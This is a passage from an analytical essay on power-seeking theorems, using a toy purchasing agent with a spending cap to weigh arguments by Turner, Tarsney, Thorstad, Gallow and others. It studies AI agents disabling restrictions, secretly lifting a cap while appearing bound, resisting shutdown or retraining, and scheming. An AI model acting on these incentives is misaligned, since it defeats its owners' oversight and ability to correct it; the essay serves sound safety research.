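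Another of Schelling's buyers, who is nearly the same as the workshop's agent, acts for a board of directors that has authorized at most $16,000 and can't meet again for months. If the seller knows all this, the buyer wins. Suppose that a motor is worth $1,400 to the workshop and that the supplier would sell it for as little as $900. A purchasing agent with a fixed $1,000 cap will pay at most $1,000. If the agent can raise its own cap, and the supplier knows that, the supplier can hold out for $1,300. The agent can therefore get motors cheaply only while the cap stands. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled seeing his ideas confirmed continually during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

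This gives an agent a reason to keep some restrictions, but not a very dependable one. If the supplier can't go below $1,100, the cap prevents the agent from buying the motor. Schelling says every such commitment carries this risk of stalemate. The supplier might also ask the owner to raise the cap, just as the seller in the house example might pay the third party to call off the bet. And the benefit depends entirely on what the supplier believes, so an agent that secretly lifts its cap can keep bargaining as though it were still bound, and pay more only when it has to. The value of commitment therefore gives the agent a reason to appear to have a cap, whether or not it actually has one.

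### When the consequences are uncertain

Owners don't always catch an agent that disables its restriction, so a realistic model should make detection probabilistic. Suppose an agent that disables its restriction has a 30% chance of being caught and shut down. Off becomes a thirteenth end state, and each goal assigns it a random reward like any other. The goals now split almost exactly in half between disabling and complying. If every goal assigned Off a reward of 0 instead, only 26% would favour disabling.

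Theorem 6.13 can't provide these numbers because its symmetry condition fails. A compliant agent is certain to get its chosen outcome, while an agent that disables the restriction has a 70% chance of getting its chosen outcome and otherwise ends up in Off. Relabelling states can't turn a certain outcome into a 70/30 gamble. Critics have made this objection more generally, arguing that the theorems almost never apply in environments with realistic randomness. Turner and colleagues state that their theorems cover random environments, which is true whenever the probabilities on the two sides match. They also acknowledge that irregular randomness can make the condition hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" cases to future work.

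In this example the conclusion is false as well as unproved. If a goal makes one of the thirteen end states worth 1 and the others 0, ten of its thirteen rearrangements favour disabling. These include the one where only Off is worth 1, so the agent disables the restriction in the hope of being caught and shut down. But if a goal makes twelve end states worth 1 and one worth 0, the agent can get 1 on either branch unless the worthless state is Off. One rearrangement therefore favours complying, none favours disabling and twelve favour neither. So disabling is not favoured for "most goals" in the theorem's sense, which requires that, for every goal, at least as many rearrangements favour disabling as favour complying. The result is the same however small the chance of detection.

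But a small departure from symmetry needn't change the result much. With independent uniform rewards and a 1% chance of detection, 74% of goals favour disabling, compared with 75% when detection is impossible. The objection therefore rules out applying the theorem as a proof, but it is a much weaker reason to reject the symmetrical model as an approximation. The accuracy of that approximation depends on the size of the risk and the distribution of goals.

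Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that redefining power cannot remove this dependence, because there is no complete ranking of situations by power such that a random agent always tends towards the higher-ranked one. The proof compares two kinds of control. For example, with ten possible outcomes, a restricted agent might be able to veto any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Without the restriction, it loses the veto but can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others.

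An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 under the restriction by vetoing the bad outcome, and 11/12 (0.92) without it. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and the rest worth 0, gets 1/9 (0.11) under the restriction and 3/12 (0.25) without it. Whether more agents would keep or remove the restriction depends on how many there are of each type, and treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine that. Any restriction that protects the agent in one way while limiting it in another could raise the same difficulty.

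### Restrictions that stand between an agent and almost everything

The trade-offs matter less when the agent stands to gain more power. Absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, is the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent with absolute power can do anything it could have done in any other position. This is another case of inclusion, so no agent that maximizes expected utility would do better in a different position. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because changing the available lotteries slightly changes their expected utility only slightly. An agent that could bring about nearly anything wouldn't need the owner's trust or a good bargaining position with suppliers.

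Tarsney expects such power to tempt most agents unless they already have very good prospects or seeking it has very large downsides. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from the result in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people have rivals and pursuing power is risky. A purchasing agent with a spending cap is an example of an agent in that kind of world. There is a stronger case for expecting a very capable system to remove a restriction when that restriction is the main thing keeping it from controlling its surroundings.

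Tarsney finds it especially interesting to calculate how many agents would seek power when their chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for them. If a failed attempt again leaves the agent with something worth 0, a rough estimate from the twelve-outcome model is that a 50% chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile for only 9% of goals.

That share depends on how many outcomes the restriction permits. If it permits one outcome instead of three and rules out nine others, the same chance of escaping makes an attempt worthwhile for 45% of goals. A very tight restriction gives the agent less to lose by trying, so an owner who tightens a restriction should also make it harder to escape.

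## Whether the count of options depends on how states are described

The percentages so far depend on counting three end states under the restriction and nine without it, but someone else might describe the same workshop differently. Suppose the three restricted outcomes are a drone, a robot arm and a printer, and the description also records which of four colours the agent paints the machine. The three end states become twelve. If the other nine stay unchanged, the share of goals that favour disabling the restriction falls from 75% to 43%, and the other 12/21, or 57%, now favour complying.

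Recording the colour on both sides would give 12 end states against 36, which restores the 75%. So a finer description leaves the percentage unchanged when it splits every outcome into the same number of states. When it splits them unequally, the percentage can change, because each state can have its own reward in the theorem of Turner and colleagues. The shuffling treats a red drone and a blue drone as no more alike than a drone and a printer.

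### Adding a log of past actions

The colour example seems unfair because it describes only one side in finer detail. But a critic of the paper found a similar problem with a rule that applies to every state.

Any environment can be changed so that each state includes a record of everything the agent has done so far. The record doesn't influence anything. In the critic's example, a student writes up every action in a blog that nobody reads. But two different series of actions can no longer lead to the same state, because their records differ. If the agent always has four actions and each has one certain result, the environment becomes a tree in which every state leads to four new states.

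POWER no longer depends on which branch the agent takes. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, then from any point the agent can choose among four new rewards at the next step, 16 at the second and 64 at the third. The average best total is therefore the same everywhere or, if the tree stops after a fixed number of steps, the same for all states at the same depth. Because any two branches have the same shape, swapping their rewards turns each goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other. So neither action is favoured by a majority of goals, even if one of them lifts a spending cap.

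The critic argues that complex environments can behave like this even without a deliberate log, because if a state specifies the location of every atom, different actions will nearly always leave different traces.

The paper's lead author accepts the mathematics but makes a good argument that shutdown still leads to a single future. For the tree to keep branching after shutdown, the log would have to keep recording the agent's choices after they stopped affecting anything else. A real security camera can't do that, because an agent that is off can't change what the camera records.

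This reply helps less with restrictions that leave the agent running. An action filter has to receive every command to check it, so it can easily log them all, including those it blocks.

### What an action filter takes away

Suppose the purchasing agent can issue four commands, one each for ordering motors, circuit boards, batteries and lasers. A filter turns any order for batteries or lasers into an order for motors. Over three steps, the filtered agent can bring about 2³ = 8 sequences of orders, compared with 4³ = 64 without the filter. But it can still issue any of 64 sequences of commands, and the filter's log will record which one it chose.

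Whether the filter removes options therefore depends on which differences matter for the agent's goal. The table assumes that the agent can switch off the filter at the start without losing anything, that this decision isn't part of the outcome, and that each distinct outcome has an independent random value. Goals not counted in either of the last two columns are indifferent.

| What the goal responds to | Outcomes with the filter | Outcomes without it | Goals that favour disabling it | Goals that favour keeping it |
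|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total stock at the end | 4 | 20 | 80% | 0% |
| Sequence of orders placed | 8 | 64 | 88% | 0% |
| Sequence of commands issued | 64 | 64 | 0% | 0% |
| Both commands and orders | 64 | 64 | 47% | 47% |

In the last row, eight outcomes are available with or without the filter, because it doesn't change the result of a permitted command. Another 56 are available only with the filter, such as asking for a laser and getting a motor, and 56 are available only without it. Because these last two numbers are equal, as many goals favor keeping the filter as favor removing it.

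An agent that wants to build a drone needs the right parts to arrive, so one of the first two rows describes it best. An agent that wants only to issue commands that please an overseer is closer to the third row, and the filter removes none of its options. The last row describes a stranger agent, which treats requesting a laser and getting a motor as a different outcome from requesting a motor and getting one. To this agent, those two outcomes are as different as a laser and a motor.

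The log loses most of its effect if the agent gives it very little weight. If the agent cares about orders and uses the commands only to break ties, 88% of goals still favour disabling the filter. About 9% now favour keeping it, because three different commands produce a motor when the filter is on, and one of the extra two may be the agent's favourite.

The paper's lead author later found the same pattern in environments without randomness. The tendency to keep options open is strongest for random goals over the agent's whole history of observations, weaker for goals over states, and absent for goals that also cover the agent's own actions. The best behaviour for a goal of this last kind would typically look like random twitching.

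### Is the model a matter of choice?

The lead author once agreed that the theorems depend on subjective modelling decisions, but came to think this was a mistake. When engineers build an agent, they decide what it observes and which outputs it can produce, and the environment determines what happens next. If what the agent sees next depends only on what it sees and does now, those facts determine the MDP.

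The lead author's example is the video game Pac-Man, in which touching a ghost can end the game. Most goals favour avoiding the ghost, because "game over" is a single state that the player can't leave. If "game over" were instead an enormous number of states that look alike to us, and the agent could choose among them, most goals would favour running into the ghost. Whether "game over" is one state or many depends on what the agent receives as input, which anyone can check. An agent that sees only the game screen can't distinguish between versions of "game over" that look the same on the screen.

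In the workshop, if the purchasing agent's input contains stock levels and the filter's setting but no command history, the log isn't part of its state and the 64 command sequences don't count as separate outcomes.

Critics responded that the choice of design is itself the modelling choice. A designer could give a Pac-Man agent just three states: the start, being caught and surviving. Avoiding the ghost would then leave the agent with no more options than being caught. One of these critics was not very worried, and expected designers to reject models this crude because they perform badly, and models with pointless logs because they are too complex. The same actions would probably count as power-seeking in all the models in between.

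The lead author replied that a forecast can take this into account. We start with how the environment works, then add our beliefs about which designs people will build and what goals agents with each design will have. This procedure doesn't let us choose the number of states to suit our argument.

That is a good answer to the charge of subjectivity, but it makes the theorem's conclusion depend on engineering details that seem to have little to do with the restriction. Two purchasing agents could have the same filter and the same goal of buying certain parts, yet fall under different rows of the table because only one receives its own command history.

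Some agents do work from such a history. The critic who proposed the action log also described a sales chatbot whose state is everything it and the customer have written so far. If the chatbot can keep adding text after the customer has left, its state graph is an evenly branching tree by design, and POWER is equal everywhere. The lead author agreed and concluded that most goals over such text give the chatbot no reason to prefer one kind of message to another.

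The critic was unconvinced, because a chatbot that maximizes payments might still do best by sending text that takes over the customer's computer. The lead author answered that this is one particular goal, while the theorem is about most goals. Both points are correct, so an owner can learn little from the count in this case. If a purchasing agent works from a complete transcript, there may be no majority of goals that favour lifting its cap, but its actual goal, if that is to build drones, may still favour lifting it.

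Adding the log need not change the result if we carry over all the goals from the model without a log and add no others. Each of these goals gives the same reward to states that differ only in their logs, so it favours the same actions as before. The lead author makes this point and notes that such goals have a very special structure within the larger model. Adding the log changes the result only because it brings in many new goals whose rewards depend on the log. The disagreement over how to describe states is therefore about which goals to count.

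### Dreamland

Thorstad instead changes the number of options by adding real states to the environment. The reply that the agent's design determines the model doesn't address this case, because a designer could build what Thorstad describes.

The argument starts with an agent that can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room contains a few connected states, so most goals favour either room over shutdown. Thorstad then replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each Dreamland state involves a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

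If Dreamland is large enough, we can pair every state in a room with a different state in Dreamland, so that any route around the room has a matching route there. Dreamland then contains a copy of the room's options. By the same theorem, at least as many versions of any goal favour Dreamland as favour the room, at every discount rate. So it seems that an agent that would resist being shut down could be persuaded to stay in Dreamland forever, counting sheep.

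An owner could try this with a spending cap. In the model with three end states under the restriction and nine beyond it, a compliant agent could also be allowed to choose one of seventeen screensavers to display forever. There would then be twenty harmless end states under the restriction, and 20/29 of goals, or 69%, would favour complying. With 888 screensavers, the share would be 99%.

Thorstad argues that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remove, because designers can teach agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If agents would treat a huge network much as they treat a single shutdown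 state, we can't infer much about their behaviour from the fact that shutdown is a single state. In an earlier version of the critique, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad adds that defenders would then need to discuss how agents actually evaluate states, and could no longer use most of the theorem's results.

It is consistent to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, but hard to believe, because it implies that a company could protect its bank account just by offering its purchasing agent 888 screensavers. The 75% in the original model and the 99% come from the same assumption about goals, so anyone who treats the first as a forecast should treat the second as one too. If that assumption is wrong, the original 75% loses its support as well.

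### Goals that treat similar states alike

The other answer seems much more plausible, and it leaves defenders in a stronger position than Thorstad suggests. They must stop counting individual states, but they can still count kinds of outcome.

Suppose each goal assigns a single random value to all seventeen screensavers. The restricted agent then effectively has four outcomes to choose from, its original three and "display a screensaver". An agent that disables the restriction still has nine, so 9/13 of goals, or 69%, favour disabling it. By coincidence, the earlier count also gave 69%, but in favour of keeping the restriction. If each screensaver's value differs from the shared value by a random amount of up to 0.05 in either direction, 66% of goals still favour disabling.

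The paper's lead author has extended the theory to goals that depend only on certain features of a state. Grouping states by those features can strengthen the tendency. For example, a restricted agent might have two end states, both drones, while an unrestricted agent has three: two robot arms and a printer. Counting states gives 3/5 (60%) in favour of disabling the restriction, while counting types of machine gives 2/3 (67%).

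The extension applies only when relabelling the states also amounts to relabelling the features, which it does not always do. Suppose each goal values outcomes only by the number of parts, multiplied by a positive or negative weight. If complying yields 5 parts and disabling the restriction yields 20, agents with a positive weight disable it and agents with a negative weight comply. Because there is only one feature, no swap of features can turn one kind of goal into the other. The theorem therefore doesn't show that most goals favour either choice, and the split depends on how many goals have a positive weight.

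Defenders also have to group the outcomes beyond the restriction. If the nine outcomes a higher cap makes available are brands of the same motor, and goals don't distinguish between brands, they count as one outcome against the original three. Only 25% of goals then favour disabling the cap, even without any screensavers.

Shutdown is an easier case for defenders. They can treat Dreamland and Off as a single kind of outcome and still argue that a running agent can bring about many outcomes that it is likely to value differently. Thorstad is right that this is a claim about how agents value outcomes, which the theorem doesn't prove. The claim is reasonable for a capable agent that would otherwise be off, but whether it is reasonable for a spending cap depends on what the money would buy. A cap that rules out only premium brands of motor affects few goals, however many brands there are, while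 one too low to buy any motor would affect nearly every goal that involves building a robot.

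## Whether actual goals resemble the goals the theorem counts

Suppose we have settled how to describe the workshop, and three-quarters of possible goals favour disabling the restriction. It would be natural to conclude that the purchasing agent will probably disable it. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. For any goal, at least as many of its rearrangements favour disabling the restriction as favour complying.
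2. The agent is as likely to have one rearrangement of a goal as any other.
3. The agent does what is optimal for the goal it has.

Turner and colleagues' theorem proves the first premise when its conditions hold. The third premise depends on how training shapes behaviour. The second, the symmetry assumption, is about which goals agents actually end up with, and no theorem about MDPs can prove it. Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of one goal its orbit, and acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others.

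A fairly small bias in which goals designers produce can reverse the result. Of the twelve goals that each value only one of the workshop's end states, nine favour disabling the restriction. If designers are three times as likely to produce each of the three compliant goals as each of the other nine, the agent is as likely to comply as to disable the restriction. If they are ten times as likely, the chance that the agent disables it falls to 23%.

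The larger the majority of goals that favour disabling the restrictions, the more strongly actual goals must be biased towards complying to outweigh it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proved that extra symmetries in an environment strengthen the tendency to favour disabling, answering a question Turner and colleagues had raised. In the workshop, we can divide the nine unrestricted end states into three groups of three and swap the restricted end states with each group in turn. Every goal that favours complying then yields three different goals that favour disabling, so the guarantee rises from "at least as many" to "at least three times as many". In a toy environment with shutdown and three other states where the agent can stay, at least three-quarters of the reward functions in every orbit make it optimal to avoid shutdown. Turner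 and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

Deliberate choice regularly produces outcomes that would have far less than a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at random. A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10^67 possible orders, almost all of them jumbled, but a new pack comes sorted because the factory sorts it. Turner and colleagues concede a similar point about goals. They say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power if we have no other information, but that we do have other information, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function.

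### What shuffled goals tell us about one agent

Thorstad objects that facts about shuffled goals are "motivationally inert". In Thorstad's example, an agent can shut down or enter one of two rooms, each with an entrance and two further states. The agent values shutdown at 3, the two further states in the left room at 2 each, those in the right room at 1 each, and its starting point and both entrances at 0. It shuts itself down because it values shutdown most.

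The agent goes right if we swap the 3 with one of the 1s, and left if we swap it with one of the 2s. The list has 1,680 distinct rearrangements, and for a fully patient agent only 321 of them (19%) make shutdown the single best choice. The other arrangements don't affect what the agent does, because it acts on the values it has. Turner and colleagues note that their results still hold when we know exactly which reward function the agent will optimize, so the theorem remains true even when we can predict with certainty that this agent will shut down.

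The count could still matter if the agent could easily have had one of the other arrangements. Thorstad considers this the most natural way to understand the worry, but doubts that it applies to intelligent agents with reasonable training. Suppose Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Different parents and genes might have changed Thorstad in many ways, but could not easily have swapped those two values. With blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 added, there are 24 ways to arrange the values, and 18 of them make some crime the best option, but this does not make Thorstad any more likely to commit one.

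This is a good objection to treating the count as a forecast. It is most persuasive for the outcomes Thorstad has in mind, such as the disempowerment of humanity, because almost any sensible training would teach an agent that they are terrible. It is less clearly persuasive for a spending cap, where the relevant swap might be between wanting basic parts and wanting better ones. A training process that could never produce a desire to murder might easily produce either of these. Thorstad also grants that the claim is hard to assess in Turner and colleagues' model, which doesn't include learning or training.

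### Defending symmetry by difficulty or by ignorance

One defence of the symmetry assumption is that good intentions may not help designers much. Turner and colleagues say it may be hard to specify members of an orbit that don't favour harmful power-seeking. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad replies that this claim needs its own argument. A model that assumes nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment.

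Even if designers often fail to give agents the goals they intend, it doesn't follow that the agents' goals are distributed symmetrically, because a goal close to the intended one differs from a goal drawn at random. Suppose an owner wants drones built within budget. Flawed training might produce an agent that wants drones at any price, but it is unlikely to produce one that wants the shelves empty. The agent that wants drones at any price has a strong reason to remove the budget cap. Realistic training failures could therefore favour removing restrictions more often than random goals do, or less often, depending on which mistakes training tends to make.

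The other defence appeals to ignorance. Tarsney assumes symmetry because someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to expect it to value one outcome more than another. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and accepts that their values may predictably disincline them to seek power. The count describes a default tendency. Tarsney says a warning about real agents also requires the premises that high intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular goals, and that it is hard to be confident before deployment that training has removed the tendency.

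Suppose an owner is 90% confident that training has made the agent respect its cap, and treats its goal as a random draw if training has failed. With 75% of random goals favouring removal, the chance of removal is 7.5%. An owner who is only 50% confident should put it at 37.5%. The result depends mostly on the owner's confidence in the training, which can't be derived from the theorem. Tarsney is unsure whether reliable training will be hard.

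### The dispute over counting arguments

Elsewhere in AI safety, people have also inferred the probability of bad goals from the number of possible goals. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the usual form of the argument, which is that we are drawing from a space with many more Xs than Ys, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) criticized an argument of this form about scheming. A scheming AI plans to escape and gain power while deceiving people into thinking that it shares their interests. The AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument in a report. It holds that schemers could have many different goals, while a non-scheming AI must have benign motives, so there are more possible schemers.

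Belrose and Pope compare this with an argument about overfitting, in which a neural network matches its training examples but fails on new ones. Far more functions match the training examples and fail on new ones than match them and succeed, so a simple count implies that trained networks should almost always overfit. In practice, they often do well on new examples.

Being able to list the possibilities does not make them equally likely. Two dice can give eleven totals, but 7 is six times as likely as 2 because six combinations produce 7 and only one produces 2. Similarly, many more settings of a network's parameters may produce one behaviour than another, and training may favour some settings over others.

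Belrose later explained that the counting argument fails if we reject the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when we have no evidence to separate them. Belrose thinks the most plausible way to save the argument is to use the philosopher Michael Huemer's restricted version of the principle, which applies only to the most basic facts, the ones that explain the others. With dice, these would be the faces of each die, not the totals. Goals would be basic in this sense only if they were real components of an AI system that explain its behaviour, and Belrose and Pope also reject the view that they are.

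Critics replied that Carlsmith had explained the strict version of the argument without endorsing it, and had warned against applying indifference without considering which networks training tends to produce. Carlsmith's own version was deliberately hazy. He argued that many kinds of goal would lead to scheming, that the alternatives seem more specific, and that nobody knows enough about which kinds training favours to rule out schemers.

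Carlsmith defended this version with an example about guessing whether someone called Bob went to a Chinese restaurant. Even if counting the options has already misled us about how Bob spends his leisure time, Carlsmith doubts that this should change our guess about the restaurant much, and asks what better method we have. Being agnostic often means giving a high probability to something that turns out to be false. Another critic added that researchers had already found ways to prevent overfitting by the time anyone could cite its absence, whereas nobody has yet found a sure way to prevent scheming.

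Some critics were also willing to count parameter settings instead of functions. A defender of the essay replied that the correct version would weight each setting by the probability that engineers actually initialize a network with it. The defender said this version would no longer rely on indifference and would instead be a claim about how training works.

The symmetry assumption is weaker than indifference among all goals, because it only requires each goal to be as likely as its own rearrangements. Such an assumption is justified for the dice, because they are alike and we throw them in the same way, so a 2 on the first and a 5 on the second is exactly as likely as the reverse. For it to be justified in the workshop, training would have to treat outcomes with the cap in place and outcomes without it alike, but most owners design their training to treat them differently.

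### Goals that refer to the restriction

An agent's goal may depend only on which parts arrive, or it may also place some value on the cap being in force or being gone. Suppose a goal adds 0.3 to every outcome with the cap in force. If we swap each outcome under the cap with the one where the same parts are bought without it, the bonus moves to the outcomes without the cap. So for every goal that values the cap being in force, the orbit contains a goal that values it being gone just as much. The swap doesn't change a goal that ignores the cap.

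Under the symmetry assumption, an agent is therefore as likely to prefer intact caps as broken ones. This is Tarsney's even split between aversion to power and attraction to it, which is reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about the agent. But owners have good reasons to penalize agents for breaking caps and hardly any reason to reward them for it.

The table uses the earlier example, in which three of the nine outcomes are permitted and all three remain available after the restriction is removed. Some agents dislike the act of removal by the amount shown, and all the others like it at least slightly. Each percentage is the share of agents that do better by removing the restriction.

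| Agents that dislike removal | Dislike of 0.1 | Dislike of 0.3 | Dislike of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 60% | 53% |
| 95% | 49% | 24% | 11% |
| 100% | 47% | 20% | 6% |

If training produces only a weak dislike, it can break the symmetry in nearly every agent and still leave about half of them better off without the restriction. A strong dislike reduces that share much more, but a dislike of 0.5 is large in this example, because the best possible outcome is worth only 1 more than the worst.

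Exactly what the agent dislikes also matters. If it values the cap being in force, it has a reason to stop its owner from raising the cap, which is a problem if the workshop grows and the owner may need a higher one. The agent has no such reason if it is averse only to being the one who lifts the cap.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an AI system's desires are drawn at random, and asks what we could then predict. The model treats basic parts with the cap in force and basic parts with the cap lifted as different outcomes, with independent values. All values have the same average, and each is equally likely to be above or below it by any given amount.

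On these assumptions, an agent choosing between two acts with fixed consequences is equally likely to prefer either, however different the acts are. So if the agent must choose whether to lift the cap and has no choices to make afterwards, the chance that it prefers to lift it is 50%.

When an agent has three or more acts to choose from, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. An uncertain act averages over several outcomes, so it is less likely to be extremely good or extremely bad by the agent's own standards, and the best of several acts tends to be an extreme one. If the values of the outcomes follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared outcome probabilities. This square root is 1 for an act with a certain result and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely results.

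Suppose the agent can keep ordering as usual, ask the owner for a bigger budget, or lift the cap itself. The first two acts have certain results, but lifting the cap has four equally likely results because the owner's reaction is hard to predict. Lifting the cap is then the best act for 28% of agents, and each of the others is best for 36%. More uncertainty would lower the 28%, but never below 25%. Gallow proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1) of being chosen, which is 25% for three acts.

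Gallow also finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. In one example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize tomorrow. With twelve prizes over twelve days and independent values, it waits on the first day with probability 11/12, because only one of the twelve plans takes the first prize. The same reasoning gave the 75% for permanently disabling the workshop's restriction.

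These biases can conflict. Suppose each of the nine plans available without the restriction now has four equally likely results of its own, while the three plans available under the restriction still have certain results. With normally distributed values, the share of agents that prefer to disable the restriction falls from 75% to about 46%, so a slight majority prefer to keep it even though disabling it would give them three times as many plans.

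On the off-switch, Gallow concludes that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards self-preservation. In Gallow's example, an agent can take a safe option that keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Most of its possible plans involve playing at least once, so an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option, other things being equal. Gallow finds no general tendency for randomly chosen desires to favour survival, resources or better technology, and thinks that whether an agent tries to stay alive will depend heavily on the details of its situation.

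The remaining bias is towards keeping one's present desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. If it keeps its desires, it gets the better of two outcomes, and if it changes them, it gets one fixed outcome. If the values of these three outcomes are independent, it prefers to keep its desires two-thirds of the time. Gallow notes that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change what it wants. That would make retraining a less reliable safeguard for its owner.

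Gallow assumes that values are independent, which excludes any goal that values basic parts equally with and without the cap. An engineer who never thought about the cap would specify exactly this kind of goal, and the 50% result doesn't apply to it. The model is more useful as a warning that "random goals" can mean several things, each of which gives a different prediction.

### Goals built from features

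Designers usually reward things they can measure, such as touchdowns in a football game or a solved Rubik's cube, rather than assigning a separate value to every state. Most rearrangements of such a goal would give one state a high reward and a nearly identical state a low one, with no simple rule behind the difference, and nobody is likely to produce them. Turner accepts this criticism but has worked out that the argument still holds if the rearrangement it uses turns every plausible goal that favours complying into another plausible goal.

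Whether this condition holds depends on the features. If goals depend only on whether the agent is on or off, as many favour being off as being on, although counting individual states might have given a ratio of a thousand to one in favour of staying on. In a strategy game like StarCraft, by contrast, a designer might reward an agent for a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end. If any weight is positive, a well-trained agent will gather that resource and try to survive. It will still do so if the designer reshuffles the weights, but not if the designer makes them all negative.

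The purchasing agent could have a similar goal. Suppose it gets 5 points per motor, 2 per circuit board and 1 per battery, and loses 20 for lifting the cap. It can buy two parts with the cap in place and five without it. It can score at most 10 points if it complies and 5 if it lifts the cap (25 − 20), so it complies.

There are 24 ways to shuffle the four weights. In 18 of them, the penalty falls on one of the parts and the agent earns points for lifting the cap, so these 18 goals, 75% of the total, favour lifting it. An owner with one of these goals would penalise the agent for buying, say, motors and reward it for breaking its spending limit. The other six leave the penalty where the owner put it and only swap the values of the parts around. An owner might easily have one of these six goals, and all six favour complying.

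If the penalty is 10 points instead of 20, lifting the cap earns 15 points and complying earns 10, and lifting it scores higher under all 24 goals. An owner who knows the agent's goal has roughly this form can compare the penalty with the value of three extra motors instead of counting goals.

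## From optimal policies to trained agents

So far we have assumed that the agent always does what is best for its goal, but real agents are less reliable. Developers train them by making many small adjustments to a neural network, and the resulting network may perform poorly or become good at something nobody intended. A proof about optimal policies could be correct and still not apply to such an agent.

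### Agents that don't choose well

In the workshop model with three restricted end states and nine others, an agent that picks its favourite end state disables the restriction under 75% of goals. An agent that picks its least favourite also does so under 75% of goals, because each of the twelve is equally likely to be its least favourite. Averaged over goals, the probability of disabling the restriction is also 75% for an agent that picks at random among the end states it values at 0.5 or more, and for one that ignores its goal and rolls a twelve-sided die.

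*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* traces the majority to a more general property, retargetability, rather than to the agent's skill at getting what it wants. A decision procedure takes in a parameter, such as a reward function, and gives each outcome a probability. Call the restricted outcomes A and the unrestricted ones B. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if some fixed way of reshuffling the parameter makes B more likely than A whenever the original setting made A more likely than B.

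Suppose n different reshufflings do this, the procedure accepts all the reshuffled settings, and no two of those settings coincide. Theorem 3.6 in the paper then guarantees that at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour B as favour A. The three-to-one guarantee for the workshop is a special case.

The parameter doesn't have to be a goal. One of the paper's examples amounts to a dial with six positions, where position 1 produces A and the other five produce B. Swapping position 1 with any other position changes the result from A to B, so the dial is retargetable. A procedure that produces A at every setting isn't retargetable, because reshuffling the settings can't change the result.

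Many models of imperfect decision-making also have the property. They include agents that choose better outcomes more often but not always, agents that take the best of a few random plans, and agents that accept any outcome above some threshold. Some of these agents learn. In one example, an agent tries five possible first moves over many trials and settles on the one with the highest estimated reward. For each move, the shuffled reward functions that lead the agent to settle on a different one outnumber those that lead it to settle on that move by at least four to one.

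This example also shows that retargetability can favour keeping a restriction. Suppose the purchasing agent has five possible actions on its first day, and only one of them opens the settings page. If the agent is rewarded for first-day actions, it leaves the page alone for 80% of goals. If it is rewarded for end states, and the page is the only way to reach the nine unrestricted ones, it opens the page for 75% of goals. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent less worrying, but also less useful, if people can redirect it only among actions. An owner usually wants to ask for a drone and let the agent work out the steps.

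### Leaving the first room

In their main example, Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent will leave the first room in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is notoriously difficult for learning algorithms because rewards are so rare.

Suppose first that the agent plans perfectly and that its reward depends only on what the screen shows after 1,000 steps. The agent can reach far more final screens by leaving the room, because it can then visit other rooms and collect different items and points. If it can reach a thousand times as many, the shuffled reward functions that favour leaving outnumber those that favour staying by at least a thousand to one.

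Real learning algorithms can't search every possibility. Suppose the agent instead gets a fixed reward for each item it holds at the end. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room. No choice of rewards will make it leave, so it isn't retargetable. A better algorithm might also explore the next three rooms and find a sword there. If it still produces an agent that stays in the first room with the key, the reward for the key must be higher than the reward for the sword, and swapping the two rewards makes the agent leave to get the sword. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more thoroughly, is probably even easier to retarget.

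These conclusions come from semi-formal arguments, and the paper reports no training runs. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power. In 2022 they wrote that trained agents weren't yet dangerous because they couldn't learn the complex series of actions needed to stay on against their designers' wishes. That explanation is out of date, because language models have since avoided shutdown in experiments.

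But the theorem is still a count of parameter settings, and somebody chooses the setting. Five of the dial's six positions favour B, but a person who wants A can turn it to 1. Retargetability helps the owner too, because a training procedure that can produce an agent for any of the workshop's twelve end states can produce one for any of the three restricted ones. We can use the count as a forecast only if we again assume that developers are as likely to use one shuffled setting as another.

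The first room also resembles a restriction that holds throughout training. Turner and Tadepalli note that if the agent never leaves the room, rewards outside it can't affect what the agent learns. Similarly, if the purchasing agent has no way to lift its cap during training, changing the rewards for uncapped outcomes makes no difference to the trained agent. Nobody can use those rewards to retarget it, so the theorem doesn't apply. We still don't know what the agent will do if it later has a cap that it can lift.

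### Training rewards and learned goals

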